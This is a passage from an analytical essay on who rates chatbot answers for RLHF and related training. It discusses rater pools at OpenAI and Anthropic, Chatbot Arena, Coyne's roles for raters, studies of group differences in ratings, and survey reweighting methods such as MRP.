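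Applicants first took a screening test in which they flagged sensitive text and ranked answers. The researchers measured how often these choices matched their own. They also scored applicants' written replies to delicate prompts from 1 to 7, and asked applicants for which topics and cultural groups they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. The researchers looked for at least 75% agreement and a score of 6, but did not apply these limits strictly. They wanted raters who were alert to the preferences of different groups, but they could not legally hire people by demographic traits.

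Such a test favours people who judge as the researchers do. Suppose two applicants are equally careful, but one finds jokes about religion more hurtful and so disagrees with the researchers more often. The researchers are more likely to reject her, so her view is less likely to influence the reward model.

Only 19 of the contractors answered a voluntary survey. The published percentages imply that 18 gave their nationality: four were Filipino, four Bangladeshi and three American, and the other seven each had a different nationality. If the pool had exactly 40 members, it could have included from three to 25 Americans. About three quarters of the respondents were under 35, and nearly 90% had a degree.

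The raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. To save money, the researchers usually had only one contractor label each comparison. If every comparison was between two answers, this rate means at least about one label in six went against the majority view in the pool, and with a single label nobody can tell which ones did. Ouyang and colleagues also hired a second group of raters to see whether the model would please people who had not helped to train it. This group had not taken the screening test, but it was hired through the same two companies, so it could not show how people outside those companies would rate the model.

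The labels also depended on the instructions. The researchers told raters to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness while collecting training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The same rater could therefore rank a clear answer to a dangerous request high under the first instructions and low under the second.

Ouyang and colleagues discuss these influences in a section headed "Who are we aligning to?". They name the raters, the OpenAI customers who supplied most of the prompts, and themselves, since they wrote the instructions. The customers came from a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees, so they were not representative even of people who use language models. The researchers do not claim that any of these groups is the right source of preferences. They showed that a model can follow the preferences of a particular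 group, which is a much narrower result than showing that it follows "human preferences".

### Anthropic's most prolific crowdworkers

For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic recruited mainly experienced Mechanical Turk workers in the United States and largely let them decide what counted as helpful or harmful. When the researchers reviewed the pool, roughly 20 people had supplied about 80% of the data. The researchers read these people's conversations and kept the best writers, guessing that they would also be good judges of answers. They did not select raters for agreement, and later found that their own choices matched the raters' about 63% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

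The final dataset had about 162,000 comparisons, but the number of people behind them matters more for any claim about people. If raters contribute unequally, the precision of an average depends on

effective number of raters = 1 / (sum of the squared shares of the labels).

Twenty people who each supply 4% of the labels together add 20 × 0.04² = 0.032 to the sum of squared shares. The effective number of raters is the number of equal contributors who would give the same uncertainty from differences between raters. Here it is at most 1/0.032, or about 31, even if thousands of other people supply the remaining fifth of the labels. It would be lower still if a few of the 20 supplied most of the group's labels.

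*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, another Anthropic paper, describes a larger pool with the same imbalance. The researchers asked 324 American crowdworkers to provoke a chatbot into harmful answers and choose the more harmful of two replies, then used these choices to train a model that scores harmlessness. About 50 of the workers made roughly 80% of the attacks, so the effective number of workers was at most about 80.

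*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) reports a demographic survey of 115 of these workers. About two thirds had a degree, compared with a third of Americans. None was under 25, two were 65 or older, and one identified as Hispanic, although nearly a fifth of Americans do. Because the survey was anonymous and counted each worker once, it does not show who the 50 most active workers were, whose choices had the most influence on the model.

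### What Anthropic disclosed in 2026

Four years later, Anthropic included a short section on crowd workers in the system card for Claude Opus 5, the safety report it published with the model in July 2026. The company says it finds workers through data platforms to choose between answers, evaluate safety and try to make the model misbehave. It also describes its standards for fair pay and safe working conditions. The section omits the number of workers, their countries, ages and languages, how Anthropic selects and instructs them, and how unevenly the labels are spread among them.

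Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), a form that the European Union requires, lists preference data among the training data for Claude Opus 5. Anthropic may also have used conversations from people who pressed a feedback button or otherwise gave permission, and data from its employees' use of internal models. The company does not say how much data came from each source or who supplied the preference labels, so outsiders cannot repeat even the rough calculation that the 2022 figures allow.

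This does not prove that Anthropic has become more secretive, because a safety report and a legal form serve different purposes from a research paper about a training method. The two documents also contain no information about what other developers disclose.

### AI feedback and written rules

Developers can also have a language model compare the answers. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) reports that early studies found this about as effective as human feedback, or better, and much cheaper. In one version, Constitutional AI, the developer writes a set of principles and a model judges which answer fits them better. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 5 towards the values in one such document, called Claude's constitution.

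In the earlier example, a user asks whether to tell a grieving friend about her late father's debts. If the rule is "Never keep financial information from someone who may need it", the model will tend to prefer the answer that advises telling her today, but if the rule is "Put the feelings of bereaved people first", it will tend to prefer the one that advises waiting. Whoever writes the rule can change the verdict in every similar case at once, whereas if one of 40 equally active raters changes her mind, at most 2.5% of the labels change.

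Published rules are easier to criticise than a pool's preferences, because anyone can read them. But rules still need interpreting. Coyne points out that the model interprets "may need it" using the text it learned from, which may reflect moral reasoning, community standards or both. That text is also a convenience sample, since it over-represents people who write and publish a lot.

The shift of influence is a matter of degree. Coyne argues that the principles in ordinary RLHF, such as "avoid harmfulness", are usually too vague to convey much of what the designers want. OpenAI's instructions were an exception because they included guidance on how to weigh helpfulness against harm. Written rules also don't make raters unnecessary, since Anthropic still employs people to choose between answers. People other than the designers can also set the rules. In a variant called Collective Constitutional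 AI, a group chosen to represent the public selects the principles, and the model applies that group's judgement to new cases.

### Public ranking sites

On public ranking sites such as Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a message, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. The operators combine the votes into scores similar to the Elo ratings of chess players. Bai and colleagues used the same scale to compare their own models, and it is the reward-model formula in other units. On this scale,

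share of votes for the higher-rated model = 1 / (1 + 10^(−lead/400)),

so a lead of 100 points means that it wins 64% of the time.

People decide for themselves whether to vote on the site. Suppose that programmers prefer model A to model B 70% of the time, and everyone else prefers A 40% of the time. If programmers cast 60% of the votes, A wins 58% of them and leads by 56 rating points. If programmers make up only 10% of chatbot users, A would win 43% of the votes among all users and trail by 49 points. The site would therefore rank A first although most users prefer B. As with the Moral Machine, more votes from the same mix of people would not correct this.

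Visitors also choose the questions, so the ranking depends on a self-selected set of tasks as well as people. For example, a model that answers programming questions well gains from every visitor who asks one. One advantage of open voting over OpenAI's screening is that it doesn't exclude people for disagreeing with the developer. The ranking can fairly describe what visitors to the site preferred when they asked their own questions.

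### Three roles for a rater pool

Whether a narrow pool is a defect depends on what the developer wants the raters to do. Coyne, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, distinguishes three roles. Under *extension*, raters apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. Under *evidence*, they help the designers learn facts about the world or the views of a community. Under *authority*, they are entitled to decide how the system behaves because they represent the wider population.

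In one example task, a user asks why a radio station banned a song, and the chatbot quotes the line that caused the ban, including a slur. Raters have to judge whether the answer is offensive. The table adapts Coyne's recommendations to this case. For the last two columns, he advises against using agreement to check raters but does not settle what should replace it, so the checks given there are suggestions.

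| | Extension | Evidence about the public | Authority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who should rate | people likely to judge as the designers would | a pool that mirrors the public, or people who know its views | a random, representative group |
| What to ask | Does this break company policy? | Would the community find this offensive? | Should the chatbot be able to write this? |
| How to check | agreement with the designers' own answers | comparison with a random sample of the public | a fair draw, and freedom from the designers' influence |
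| How to combine | one yes or no | the share who say yes | a voting rule that needs its own defence |

Suppose 40 of 200 raters belong to the group that the slur targets. Thirty of those 40 call the answer offensive, as do 40 of the other 160, which makes 70 raters, or 35%.

Under extension, the designers' view determines which ratings are correct. If company policy allows the chatbot to quote a slur when a user asks about the wording of a song, the 70 raters have made a mistake, and the company can retrain them or drop them from the pool. Five people in one office would do as well as 200 if they applied the policy consistently. A narrow pool is therefore acceptable, and selecting people who think like the designers is an advantage. The exception is when the designers' policy is to follow the public's standards. Coyne notes that they then need raters who can track those standards.

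If the raters' task is to supply evidence about the public, the 35% is the finding. Two raters picked at random would agree only about 55% of the time, so low agreement would not show that anyone had been careless. Removing the 70 dissenters would destroy the information the developer wanted. Replacing the individual labels with a majority verdict would destroy it too, because a model fitted to that verdict would predict that the answer is almost certainly inoffensive.

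A narrow pool of raters is a fault in this role. Suppose the targeted group makes up 20% of the public, as it does of these raters. If it made up only 2% of the pool, and each group judged the answer as before, the share calling it offensive would fall from 35% to 26%.

The developer might instead want to know whether the answer would hurt anyone, which is a question of fact. Coyne draws on standpoint epistemology, the view that people's social position can give them knowledge that outsiders lack. Members of the targeted group may foresee harms that others miss, so the developer has reason to recruit more of them than their share of the population. For another factual question, such as the right dose of a medicine, a small panel of pharmacists would be better than a perfect cross-section of the public.

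If the raters have authority, their decision binds the developer. A simple majority, 130 to 70, would allow the quotation, even if the 130 are wrong. Coyne argues that a lone rater has no such authority. A group can acquire it if its members are a random or representative selection of the public and the developer has agreed to accept their decision. Leaving people out is then unfair even if their votes would not have changed the result.

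He classifies the InstructGPT project mainly as extension, which fits its screening of raters for agreement with the researchers. He treats Anthropic's 2022 project as evidence because Bai and colleagues hoped to benefit from the "wisdom of the crowd", although 20 people supplied most of the labels. Coyne objects instead that the Anthropic researchers discussed hard cases with their raters in a chat channel and so mixed in their own views. But Bai and colleagues say the channel was for making sure the pay was fair and hearing about problems. OpenAI's researchers did answer questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room.

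It matters morally as well as scientifically when a developer's public description of a rater pool doesn't match the pool's real role. A company that selects raters for agreement with its staff, and then presents the result as the public's choice, appears to share responsibility for the system's behaviour with the public while keeping control of that behaviour. If the company says openly that its raters are an extension of its staff's judgement, it is at least clear who is accountable.

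Coyne recommends giving raters different roles for different questions. Designers may extend their own taste to a chatbot's tone, since the product and its reputation are theirs. For offensiveness, he favours evidence about the community's standards. For political controversies, he favours giving raters authority, because a handful of employees should not decide alone how a widely used system handles them.

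### From preference to norm

Suppose a developer finds, with a negligible margin of error, that 65% of a country's adults do not find the quoted slur offensive. The developer still needs another premise to conclude that the chatbot ought to write it.

One possible premise is that majorities tend to be right. Condorcet's jury theorem gives this some mathematical support. If 101 people judge a yes/no question independently, and each has a 60% chance of being right, their majority will be right about 98% of the time. But if each has only a 40% chance, the majority will be wrong about 98% of the time. The theorem therefore helps only someone who already knows that people do better than chance on the question. A developer can check raters' past answers about medical doses against the outcomes, but there is no similar record for moral questions.

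Majority opinion also does not seem to be what makes an act right. If a woman in the 65% learns that opinion has shifted and she is now in the minority, she can keep her view without contradicting herself. The reasons she gives for it will probably not include how many people share it.

Preferring an answer is also different from endorsing a rule. Someone may enjoy a chatbot's flattery and still think that chatbots should not flatter people. Similarly, some of the 70 raters might be offended by the slur but oppose a ban on quoting it, while others who are not offended might want a ban for the sake of those who are. A preference label does not record these opinions about the ban. In the table, only the question under authority asks for a judgement about the rule.

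A defender of democratic decisions can accept all of this and reply that a decision can be legitimate without being correct. People who disagree about what is right may still need one rule, and a fair procedure can give them reason to accept its outcome. A driver who voted against a lower speed limit can think it foolish and still recognise that the vote settled which limit applies. Coyne's authority model also relies on the idea that people with the right standing can settle a dispute without claiming to have found the correct answer, though he adds that their discretion should have limits.

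This is a good reply where reasonable people disagree and no independent standard can settle the question, but it gives much less support to existing preference data. In the two projects from 2022, the researchers chose raters who agreed with staff or wrote well, and nobody asked those raters to govern the system on the public's behalf. Users who press a feedback button are usually reacting to one answer rather than voting on a rule for everyone.

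Even a representative vote can't settle every question. One of Coyne's examples is whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 American presidential election. A representative group might legitimately decide that the chatbot should decline to answer, but its vote couldn't make a false answer true.

Majority rule can also be unfair to a group that always loses. If the people whom slurs target make up a fifth of the public, and opinion always divides as it did among the 200 raters, they will lose every vote on slurs by 65 to 35. Coyne notes that majority rule is easier to defend when people vote on many issues, because they have other chances to win, but this would not help the group if every vote were about slurs. The developer could instead also require a majority within the targeted group. The chatbot would then not quote the slur, because 30 of the group's 40 members object. The same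 labels support opposite policies under the two rules, so choosing between the rules requires a separate argument about fairness.

In 2022, Bai and colleagues wrote that researchers alone should not decide how deployed AI systems behave. They speculated that an independent organisation with ethical, legal and cultural expertise could create a shared set of preference labels, with a wider range of people influencing its decisions. Such an organisation would still have to decide which public it answers to. A random sample of American adults might have a claim to settle what a chatbot may say in the United States, but it has no obvious claim to do so for users in Kenya or India.

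## Measured differences between groups of AI raters

Who should rate AI answers, and for which public, matters in practice only if a developer would get different results from different raters. Researchers have tested this mainly by asking many people to rate the same models and comparing the rankings across groups. Newer models have since replaced the ones in these studies, but how much the rankings differ between groups matters more here than which model came first.

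### How rankings move with the sample

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) used Prolific to recruit 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries, an unusually wide range. For the United States and the United Kingdom, they used samples of roughly 300 people that Prolific matched, though not perfectly, to the census on age, ethnicity and gender. Elsewhere they opened 33 national studies, with quotas to stop the countries with the most Prolific workers from dominating. The participants were still disproportionately white, Western and educated.

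Most participants held six conversations: two about anything they liked, two about something that reflected their values, and two about a controversial subject. Up to four of 21 models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". OpenAI gave its contractors guidance on what makes an answer good, but Kirk and colleagues gave their participants none.

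The ranking of the models depended on who rated them. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among Americans, Meta's Llama 7B fell seven in Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven in Africa. The ranking also depended on the subject. Zephyr, a small open model, did well on controversial subjects and poorly when people could talk about anything, while Anthropic's Claude 2 did the opposite.

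Some of this movement is probably due to chance. When Kirk and colleagues drew random samples of 100 participants, chance alone was enough to reorder the ten leading models, because any two models are seldom compared directly. If four models picked at random from 21 answer each opening message, a given pair appears together in one conversation out of 35. The main analysis has 6,669 conversations from 1,246 people, so 100 people supply about 535, and the pair appears together in about 15 of them. The margin of error on the share won by either model is then 25 points. Even in the full data, the pair appears together only about 190 times, which gives a margin of 7 points. The ranking method also uses indirect comparisons through other models, which helps, but each region has far fewer raters than the whole dataset.

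Groups also differ in what they ask. Women and non-binary people raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men did, and Americans asked about abortion more often than people in any other region. Two groups with identical tastes could therefore rank the models differently if one asked more about subjects that a model handles badly. Kirk and colleagues reduced this problem by analysing people who had held equal numbers of each type of conversation. They also found clusters of nearly identical messages. In one, seven religious and seven non-religious people all asked whether God exists. People within such clusters still preferred different answers, so differences in subject can't explain all the disagreement.

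*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes a much larger project, HUMAINE, with 23,404 participants from the United States and the United Kingdom and 28 models. All three researchers work for Prolific, which recruited the participants from 22 overlapping groups defined by country together with age, ethnicity or political allegiance. Each participant chose a topic and wrote at least three messages, which went to two unnamed models at once. The participant then picked the better model, or declared a tie, on four specific qualities and overall.

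The researchers measured disagreement as the average number of places between each model's rank in a group and its overall rank. The average was 2.8 places for age groups, 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium, for example, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over, and fell from second to tenth between the same age groups in Britain. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first overall and did best among older people.

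A shift of 2.8 places is hard to judge without knowing how much random groups of the same size would differ. Each of the 22 groups made between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons, so each model took part in roughly 130 to 190 per group. That leaves a margin of error of about 8 percentage points on a model's share of wins, and many of the lower-ranked models were too close to tell apart. The political and ethnic groups offer a rough check. They were about as large as the age groups, so chance should have moved their rankings about as far, but they moved only about half as far. The check is imperfect because the statistical model shrinks uncertain differences towards zero by an amount it estimates separately for each trait. I still think the age difference is probably real, but the shifts of 1.3 and 1.5 places for the other two traits could be largely noise.

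Even a real difference between age groups may reflect what they ask about rather than their taste. HUMAINE's statistical model has no term for conversation topic, so if older people ask more about health and younger people more about technology, the ranking by age partly reflects how well each AI model handles those subjects. Older people who join Prolific may also use chatbots differently from others their age, and quotas don't correct for that.

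Prolific sells access to participants chosen by demographic traits, so it benefits from a finding that such traits matter. Outsiders therefore have a reason to check the analysis, and they can do so because Petrova and colleagues released their data. The results are also weak evidence about moral disagreement. In 71.5% of the conversations, people were looking for information. When participants compared the two models on trust, ethics and safety, they declared a tie 65% of the time, compared with 10% when they chose between the models overall.

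The shifts are in how people rank finished models. Neither project retrained a model on reweighted raters, so the results don't show how a chatbot would change if other people had supplied its training labels.

### From a group's average to one person's answer

It would be easy to conclude from the HUMAINE rankings that a 60-year-old wants different answers from a 25-year-old. Statisticians call this kind of reasoning, from a group's average to its individual members, the *ecological fallacy*. An invented example shows how a ranking can depend heavily on age even though age hardly predicts what any one person will choose. Suppose that equal numbers of younger and older raters compare five models:

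| Model | Comparisons won, younger raters | Rank | Comparisons won, older raters | Rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 52% | 1 | 48% | 5 |
| B | 51% | 2 | 49% | 4 |
| C | 50% | 3 | 50% | 3 |
| D | 49% | 4 | 51% | 2 |
| E | 48% | 5 | 52% | 1 |

The order reverses completely, and the average model moves 2.4 places between the two groups. But someone who uses a rater's age to guess whether they will prefer model A's answer will be right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The share of the variance in these choices that age explains is

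0.02² / 0.25 = 0.16%,

where 0.02 is the distance of each group's average from the overall average and 0.25 is the variance of a choice that is evenly split. Rankings magnify small differences between close competitors. If model A instead won 80% of its comparisons in one group and 70% in the other, the groups would differ more, but A might well come first in both.

Studies of how people label offensive language suggest that group membership is a poor guide to individuals. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, trained software to predict whether each of 5,002 American raters would call a social media comment toxic. The basic version learned about each rater only from that person's other labels, about 22 per rater in the whole dataset. They then added each rater's group by gender, age, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they shuffled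 the raters between groups at random.

The real groups did not significantly improve the predictions, and they did no better than the shuffled ones. For men, the accuracy score (0 to 100) was 68.0 without groups, 67.7 with real groups and 67.6 with shuffled groups. For women, the scores were 62.2, 62.3 and 62.4.

This is a demanding test, because a rater's earlier labels may already contain any information that knowing their group would add. Orlikowski and colleagues accept that a group's average can help when nothing else is known about a person, as is usually the case when a developer has a new user. Group differences may also be larger for particular content. The paper cites research in which LGBTQ people tended to rate homophobic comments as more toxic than other people did, and a test that uses comments on all topics could easily miss such a difference.

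Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias*, analysed English and Spanish tweets, each labelled as sexist or not by six people. They concluded that the labellers' demographic traits account for about 8% of the variation in labels, and they attributed most of the rest to the tweets themselves.

Their own estimates do not support that split. In their statistical model, the variance is 33.72 between tweets, 5.54 between individual raters and 0.30 between languages. This type of model also has a fixed variance of 3.29 for unexplained variation, which brings the total to 42.85. Tweets, raters and languages together make up 92.3% of this total, which matches the published figure. Tweets alone account for 79%, and lasting differences between raters for 13%. The remaining 8% is the fixed amount, so it does not measure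 demographics.

The share for tweets also depends on which tweets the researchers chose. A collection that runs from harmless remarks to open abuse will produce large differences between tweets, whoever rates them. If the variance between tweets had been 5 instead of 33.72, as it might be for borderline tweets, the same differences between raters would have made up 39% of the total. Choosing between two competent chatbot answers is probably more like rating borderline tweets, so a large share for the items in a study of sexist tweets does not show that the choice of raters matters little for chatbots.

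Other researchers have found clear average differences between groups, but some of these findings come from too few people. In *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023), 262 people from a Prolific sample matched to the American population each rated about 50 Reddit comments for offensiveness on a scale from 1 to 5. Black raters' scores were 0.18 points higher than Asian raters' and 0.29 higher than white raters', after adjustment for other traits. People aged 60 to 64 rated comments 0.31 points higher than those aged 18 to 25. Men and women did not differ significantly.

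The regression behind these figures accounted for differences between comments but not between individual raters, which makes the estimates look more precise than they are. If 30 of the raters were Black, which is about the number expected in such a sample, and raters' general severity had a standard deviation of 0.6 points, the average for these 30 would have a standard error of at least 0.11. The regression's standard error for the gap between Black and Asian raters is only 0.045.

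Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, reanalysed the same ratings with a model that gives each rater a personal baseline. No demographic trait still had a clear effect of its own. They found the same in a separate dataset of hate speech ratings, which also recorded raters' attitudes. Their method shrinks small and uncertain effects towards zero, and they considered up to 5,264 possible effects in one analysis, so they could easily have missed a modest difference.

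In the offensiveness ratings, two combinations of rater trait and comment wording kept a clear effect. Hateful words raised the scores of older raters more than those of younger ones, and men and women reacted differently to comments that named particular people. Because the effect of hateful words varied with age, older and younger raters could give the same average score across a mixed set of comments and still disagree about the ones that contain slurs.

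The composition of a panel matters even though a rater's group only weakly predicts individual answers, because a developer who chooses one model for everyone acts on averages. Kirk and colleagues simulated this choice with the PRISM data. They let random panels of 10 to 100 people pick the model they rated highest, then checked how other groups in the same country had rated that model. Smaller panels were more likely to make a poor choice. Models chosen by panels of only American men served the whole American sample less well than models chosen by mixed panels.

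Panels of 100 white Americans seemed to choose slightly better for the whole American sample than representative panels of 100, but their choices were worse for people who were not white. A developer who looked only at the overall average would have preferred the white panels and missed this difference.

The same analysis shows how much people disagree, whoever is on the panel. Even the most popular model among Americans was the participant's first choice only 45% of the time when it appeared beside the other models. That is well above the 25% expected from guessing if four models appear each time.

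### Preferences that the offered answers leave out

Raters can choose only among the answers they are shown. Suppose 1,000 people, a perfect random sample of a country, compare two replies to someone whose mother has just died. Four hundred of them would most like a reply that mentions prayer, but both replies are secular and differ only in length. Their labels will show only whether they prefer short replies. Recruiting more religious raters, or giving their votes extra weight, would not reveal the preference for prayer, because no vote could express it.

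To test how often this happens, Zhang, Milli and colleagues at Meta first surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India (*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, 2026). YouGov recruited national samples matched on age, gender, education and region, and in the United States also on race. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests to a chatbot, in their own language, with four answers to choose from. Three were hand-picked, one at each end of a scale of values and one in between. The fourth was the default answer from one of Meta's Llama models.

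The analysis used two scales from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. The other runs from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which stress individual autonomy. An answer at the traditional or survival end scored 0, a balanced answer 0.5, and an answer at the secular or self-expression end 1. A person's position on each scale was the average score of the answers they picked, excluding the Llama default.

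Zhang and colleagues then gave the same requests to 21 models and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to classify the answers. In English, the models' answers fell almost entirely at the secular and self-expression ends of the two scales. The researchers counted a person's preferences as matched if the person scored at least as high on both scales as the lowest-scoring model on each, and only 41% of people did. The other 59% leaned further towards tradition, survival or both than any model did.

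The 41% is weaker evidence of a clash of values than it first appears. About 70% of the requests concerned these two scales, so each person's position on each scale rests on roughly seven choices. If everyone had picked at random among the three hand-picked answers, and the lowest model scores lay at the midpoint of both scales, about 35% of people would still have counted as matched. Inconsistent raters could therefore produce a figure not far from 41%. People almost certainly did not choose at random throughout, but the percentage alone does not show how many of them hold steady preferences that the models do not meet.

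The 41% figure also depends on GPT-4o's labels, which matched the hand-made ones 80% to 91% of the time, depending on the language and the scale. If GPT-4o erred more often towards one end of a scale, every model's score would shift in that direction. The figure does not describe chatbots in general, because the pattern was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models moved towards traditional and survival values in Hindi.

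The evidence that the models' answers are alike is stronger. When developers collect preference labels, they usually generate each answer separately and show raters at most four. On average across the models, only 15% of sets of four answers generated this way included a traditional answer, and 30% included a survival answer.

To find out whether this matters for training, Zhang and colleagues took the opening messages from PRISM and replaced the human raters with GPT-4o. In each run, GPT-4o picked answers according to one of the four values, for example by always choosing the more traditional answer. They then adapted two Llama models to these choices with four methods. With PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 models, the adapted models expressed the chosen value more strongly than the unadapted ones only about half the time. The simulated raters applied the same standard to every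 pair, so the failure came mainly from the lack of variety in the answers.

The remedy is to make the answers differ on purpose. The researchers asked one model to write four answers together that "represent diverse values", instead of generating each one separately. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival answer from 30% to 53%. With the three methods that change the model itself, models trained on choices among such answers beat the originals about 70% to 90% of the time. One model prompted this way produced more useful data than 21 models prompted the usual way.

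GPT-4o both made the choices and graded the results. Zhang and colleagues reply that the same model judged every condition, so its errors cannot explain why varied answers did better. I think this is right for the comparison between the datasets, but it doesn't show whether religious people would like the new answers more.

They make a similar argument for using only two scales. If ordinary preference data can't reveal even the broadest differences in values, it is unlikely to reveal subtler ones. This is a good argument that the problem exists, but not that the remedy solves it, because someone still has to think of a difference before raters can express a view on it. For example, four replies to a grieving person might differ in how religious they are but all assume that the person should talk about their feelings. Raters choosing among them couldn't vote against that assumption.

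*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google, suggests that using models from several companies would not solve the problem. Ten people each chose between two courses of action in 2,262 everyday dilemmas, such as whether to help a friend study or get some sleep before an exam. The researchers then asked 25 models for advice. Where people were evenly divided, repeated answers from a single model favoured the same action more than 91% of the time on average. Across ten models from different families, the more common advice still had an average share of over 83%. In ten coin tosses, the more common side would have an average share of about 62%. The researchers told the models to commit to one action, so the figures may overstate the uniformity of more hedged replies.

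Zhang and colleagues used deliberately varied answers to build a public dataset called Community Alignment, with 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 raters in the same five countries. A data-labelling platform hired these raters, who are separate from the 15,000 people in the survey. Only a subset of 2,215 is balanced on age, gender and ethnicity, so the dataset does not support claims about how common a preference is in any of the five countries. Its main advantage over PRISM, where each opening message had one rater, is that at least ten people judged the same answers for 2,582 of the messages. Researchers can therefore compare people's choices without adjusting for differences in what each person asked.

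## Attempts to correct a narrow sample

A researcher whose sample has too many young people can give the older people's answers more weight. *Post-stratification* does this group by group:

estimate = sum over groups of (group's share of the population × average answer in the group).

Suppose that 800 of 1,000 online volunteers are under 30. If 70% of the younger volunteers and 40% of the older ones condemn Dana for breaking her promise, the raw figure is 64%. If only 20% of the country's adults are under 30, weighting the two age groups to match the population gives an estimate of 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 40% = 46%. Each older volunteer now counts 16 times as much as each younger one, which makes the estimate less precise. By the formula for the effective number of raters, the 1,000 answers give about as much precision as 308 equally weighted ones.

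Apart from chance error, the weighted estimate is right if every group appears in the sample and the people sampled from each group answer like the rest of that group. Suppose that the older volunteers are more forgiving than other people their age, 65% of whom would condemn Dana. The true national figure is then about 66%. The raw figure was within 2 points of this by luck, and weighting increased the error to 20 points.

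A class of students fails the first condition. If students make up a tenth of the adult population, the formula needs 0.1 × the students' average + 0.9 × everyone else's average, and the lecturer has no data for the second term. Weighting her students by age or religion doesn't help, because a 60-year-old student can represent 60-year-olds who aren't students only if being a student makes no difference to the answer, and that is what she wanted to find out.

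The formula also works for effects if each group's average effect replaces its average answer, and the same two conditions apply.

### Estimating groups with few members

Volunteers usually differ from the public in several ways, so weighting by age alone is rarely enough. But weighting by more traits splits the sample into smaller groups, until many contain one person or nobody. *Multilevel regression with post-stratification* (MRP) uses a statistical model to estimate the average answer in each group.

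Wang, Rothschild and colleagues (2015), in *Forecasting elections with non-representative polls*, applied it to a poll on Microsoft's Xbox games console before the 2012 American presidential election, in which Barack Obama defeated Mitt Romney. They proceeded in four steps:

1. They divided voters into cells by every combination of sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and 2008 vote. This gives 176,256 cells for 345,858 respondents, or about two people per cell.
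2. They fitted a regression that predicts a person's vote by adding up a contribution from each trait, such as being over 65 or living in Ohio. One model predicted whether the person backed either main candidate, and a second predicted whether that candidate was Obama.
3. The regression pulled each trait's contribution towards zero, and pulled hardest where there were few respondents to estimate it from. This is the "multilevel" part.
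4. They multiplied the predicted support in each cell by the cell's share of the electorate, which they took from exit polls of 101,638 voters in 2008, and added up the results.

A simplified example shows what the third step does. Suppose that 20 respondents from a small state favour Obama by 15 points more than their other traits predict, and that states typically depart from such predictions by about 5 points. The share of the 15 points that the model keeps is

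(20 / 0.25) / (20 / 0.25 + 1 / 0.05²) = 80 / 480 = 1/6,

where 0.25 is the variance of an evenly split yes/no answer. The state's adjustment is therefore 2.5 points. With 2,000 respondents, the model would keep 95% of the difference.

The second step allows estimates for people who hardly appear in the sample. The Xbox model has no separate term for women over 65. It adds the effect estimated for women to the effect estimated for people over 65, which assumes that the combination has no further effect. MRP therefore loosens the first condition, since each trait has to appear in the sample but not every combination. It still cannot correct the lecturer's survey, because everyone in her class is a student.

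### A games console and a vaccination survey

Men made up 93% of the Xbox sample but 47% of the electorate, and 65% of respondents were under 30, compared with 19% of voters. The raw answers pointed to a landslide for Romney. After adjustment, the estimate for the day before the election was within 0.6 percentage points of Obama's actual share of the two-party vote. Across the 50 states and Washington, DC, the average error was 2.5 points.

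Wang and colleagues also compared their subgroup estimates with the 2012 exit poll. They estimated that 49.5% of women over 65, a group few people would expect to use a games console, backed Obama, and the exit poll gave 48.5%. The fit was worse for less partisan voters. Among the 30 largest subgroups defined by two traits, the biggest gap was 7 points, for white moderates. The Xbox estimate of Obama's support was higher than the exit poll's in 20 of the 30. Wang and colleagues published after the election, so they knew the result they were trying to match, although their cell weights came from 2008.

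Less than a decade later, three surveys estimated how many American adults had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compares their estimates with the official count of doses from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The table compares the surveys' results for May 2021 with the Xbox poll.

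| Survey | Size | How people came to take part | Error after weighting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Xbox | 750,148 interviews over 45 days | chose to answer on the console | 0.6 points |
| Delphi–Facebook | about 250,000 responses a week | invitations in Facebook's news feed | 17 points too high |
| Census Household Pulse | about 75,000 per wave | texts and emails to randomly selected households | 14 points too high |
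| Axios–Ipsos | about 1,000 per wave | panel recruited by post from randomly selected addresses | 4.2 points too high |

The CDC's count may be wrong. If it was off by 5%, the Delphi–Facebook error is between 14 and 20 points and the Census error between 11 and 17. Using Meng's formula, Bradley and colleagues calculate that the Delphi–Facebook estimates in April were no more accurate than those from a random sample of fewer than 10 people.

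Both large surveys had weighted their answers. Delphi–Facebook used age, gender, state and some other attributes of Facebook users, but left out education and race. After weighting, people without a college degree were still under-represented by nearly 20 percentage points, and in the surveys they were less likely to have had a vaccine. But leaving out education cannot explain the whole error. Raising a group's share of the sample by 20 points moves the overall average by a fifth of the difference between that group and everyone else, so vaccination rates would have to differ by 85 points between graduates and other adults for this to remove a 17-point error.

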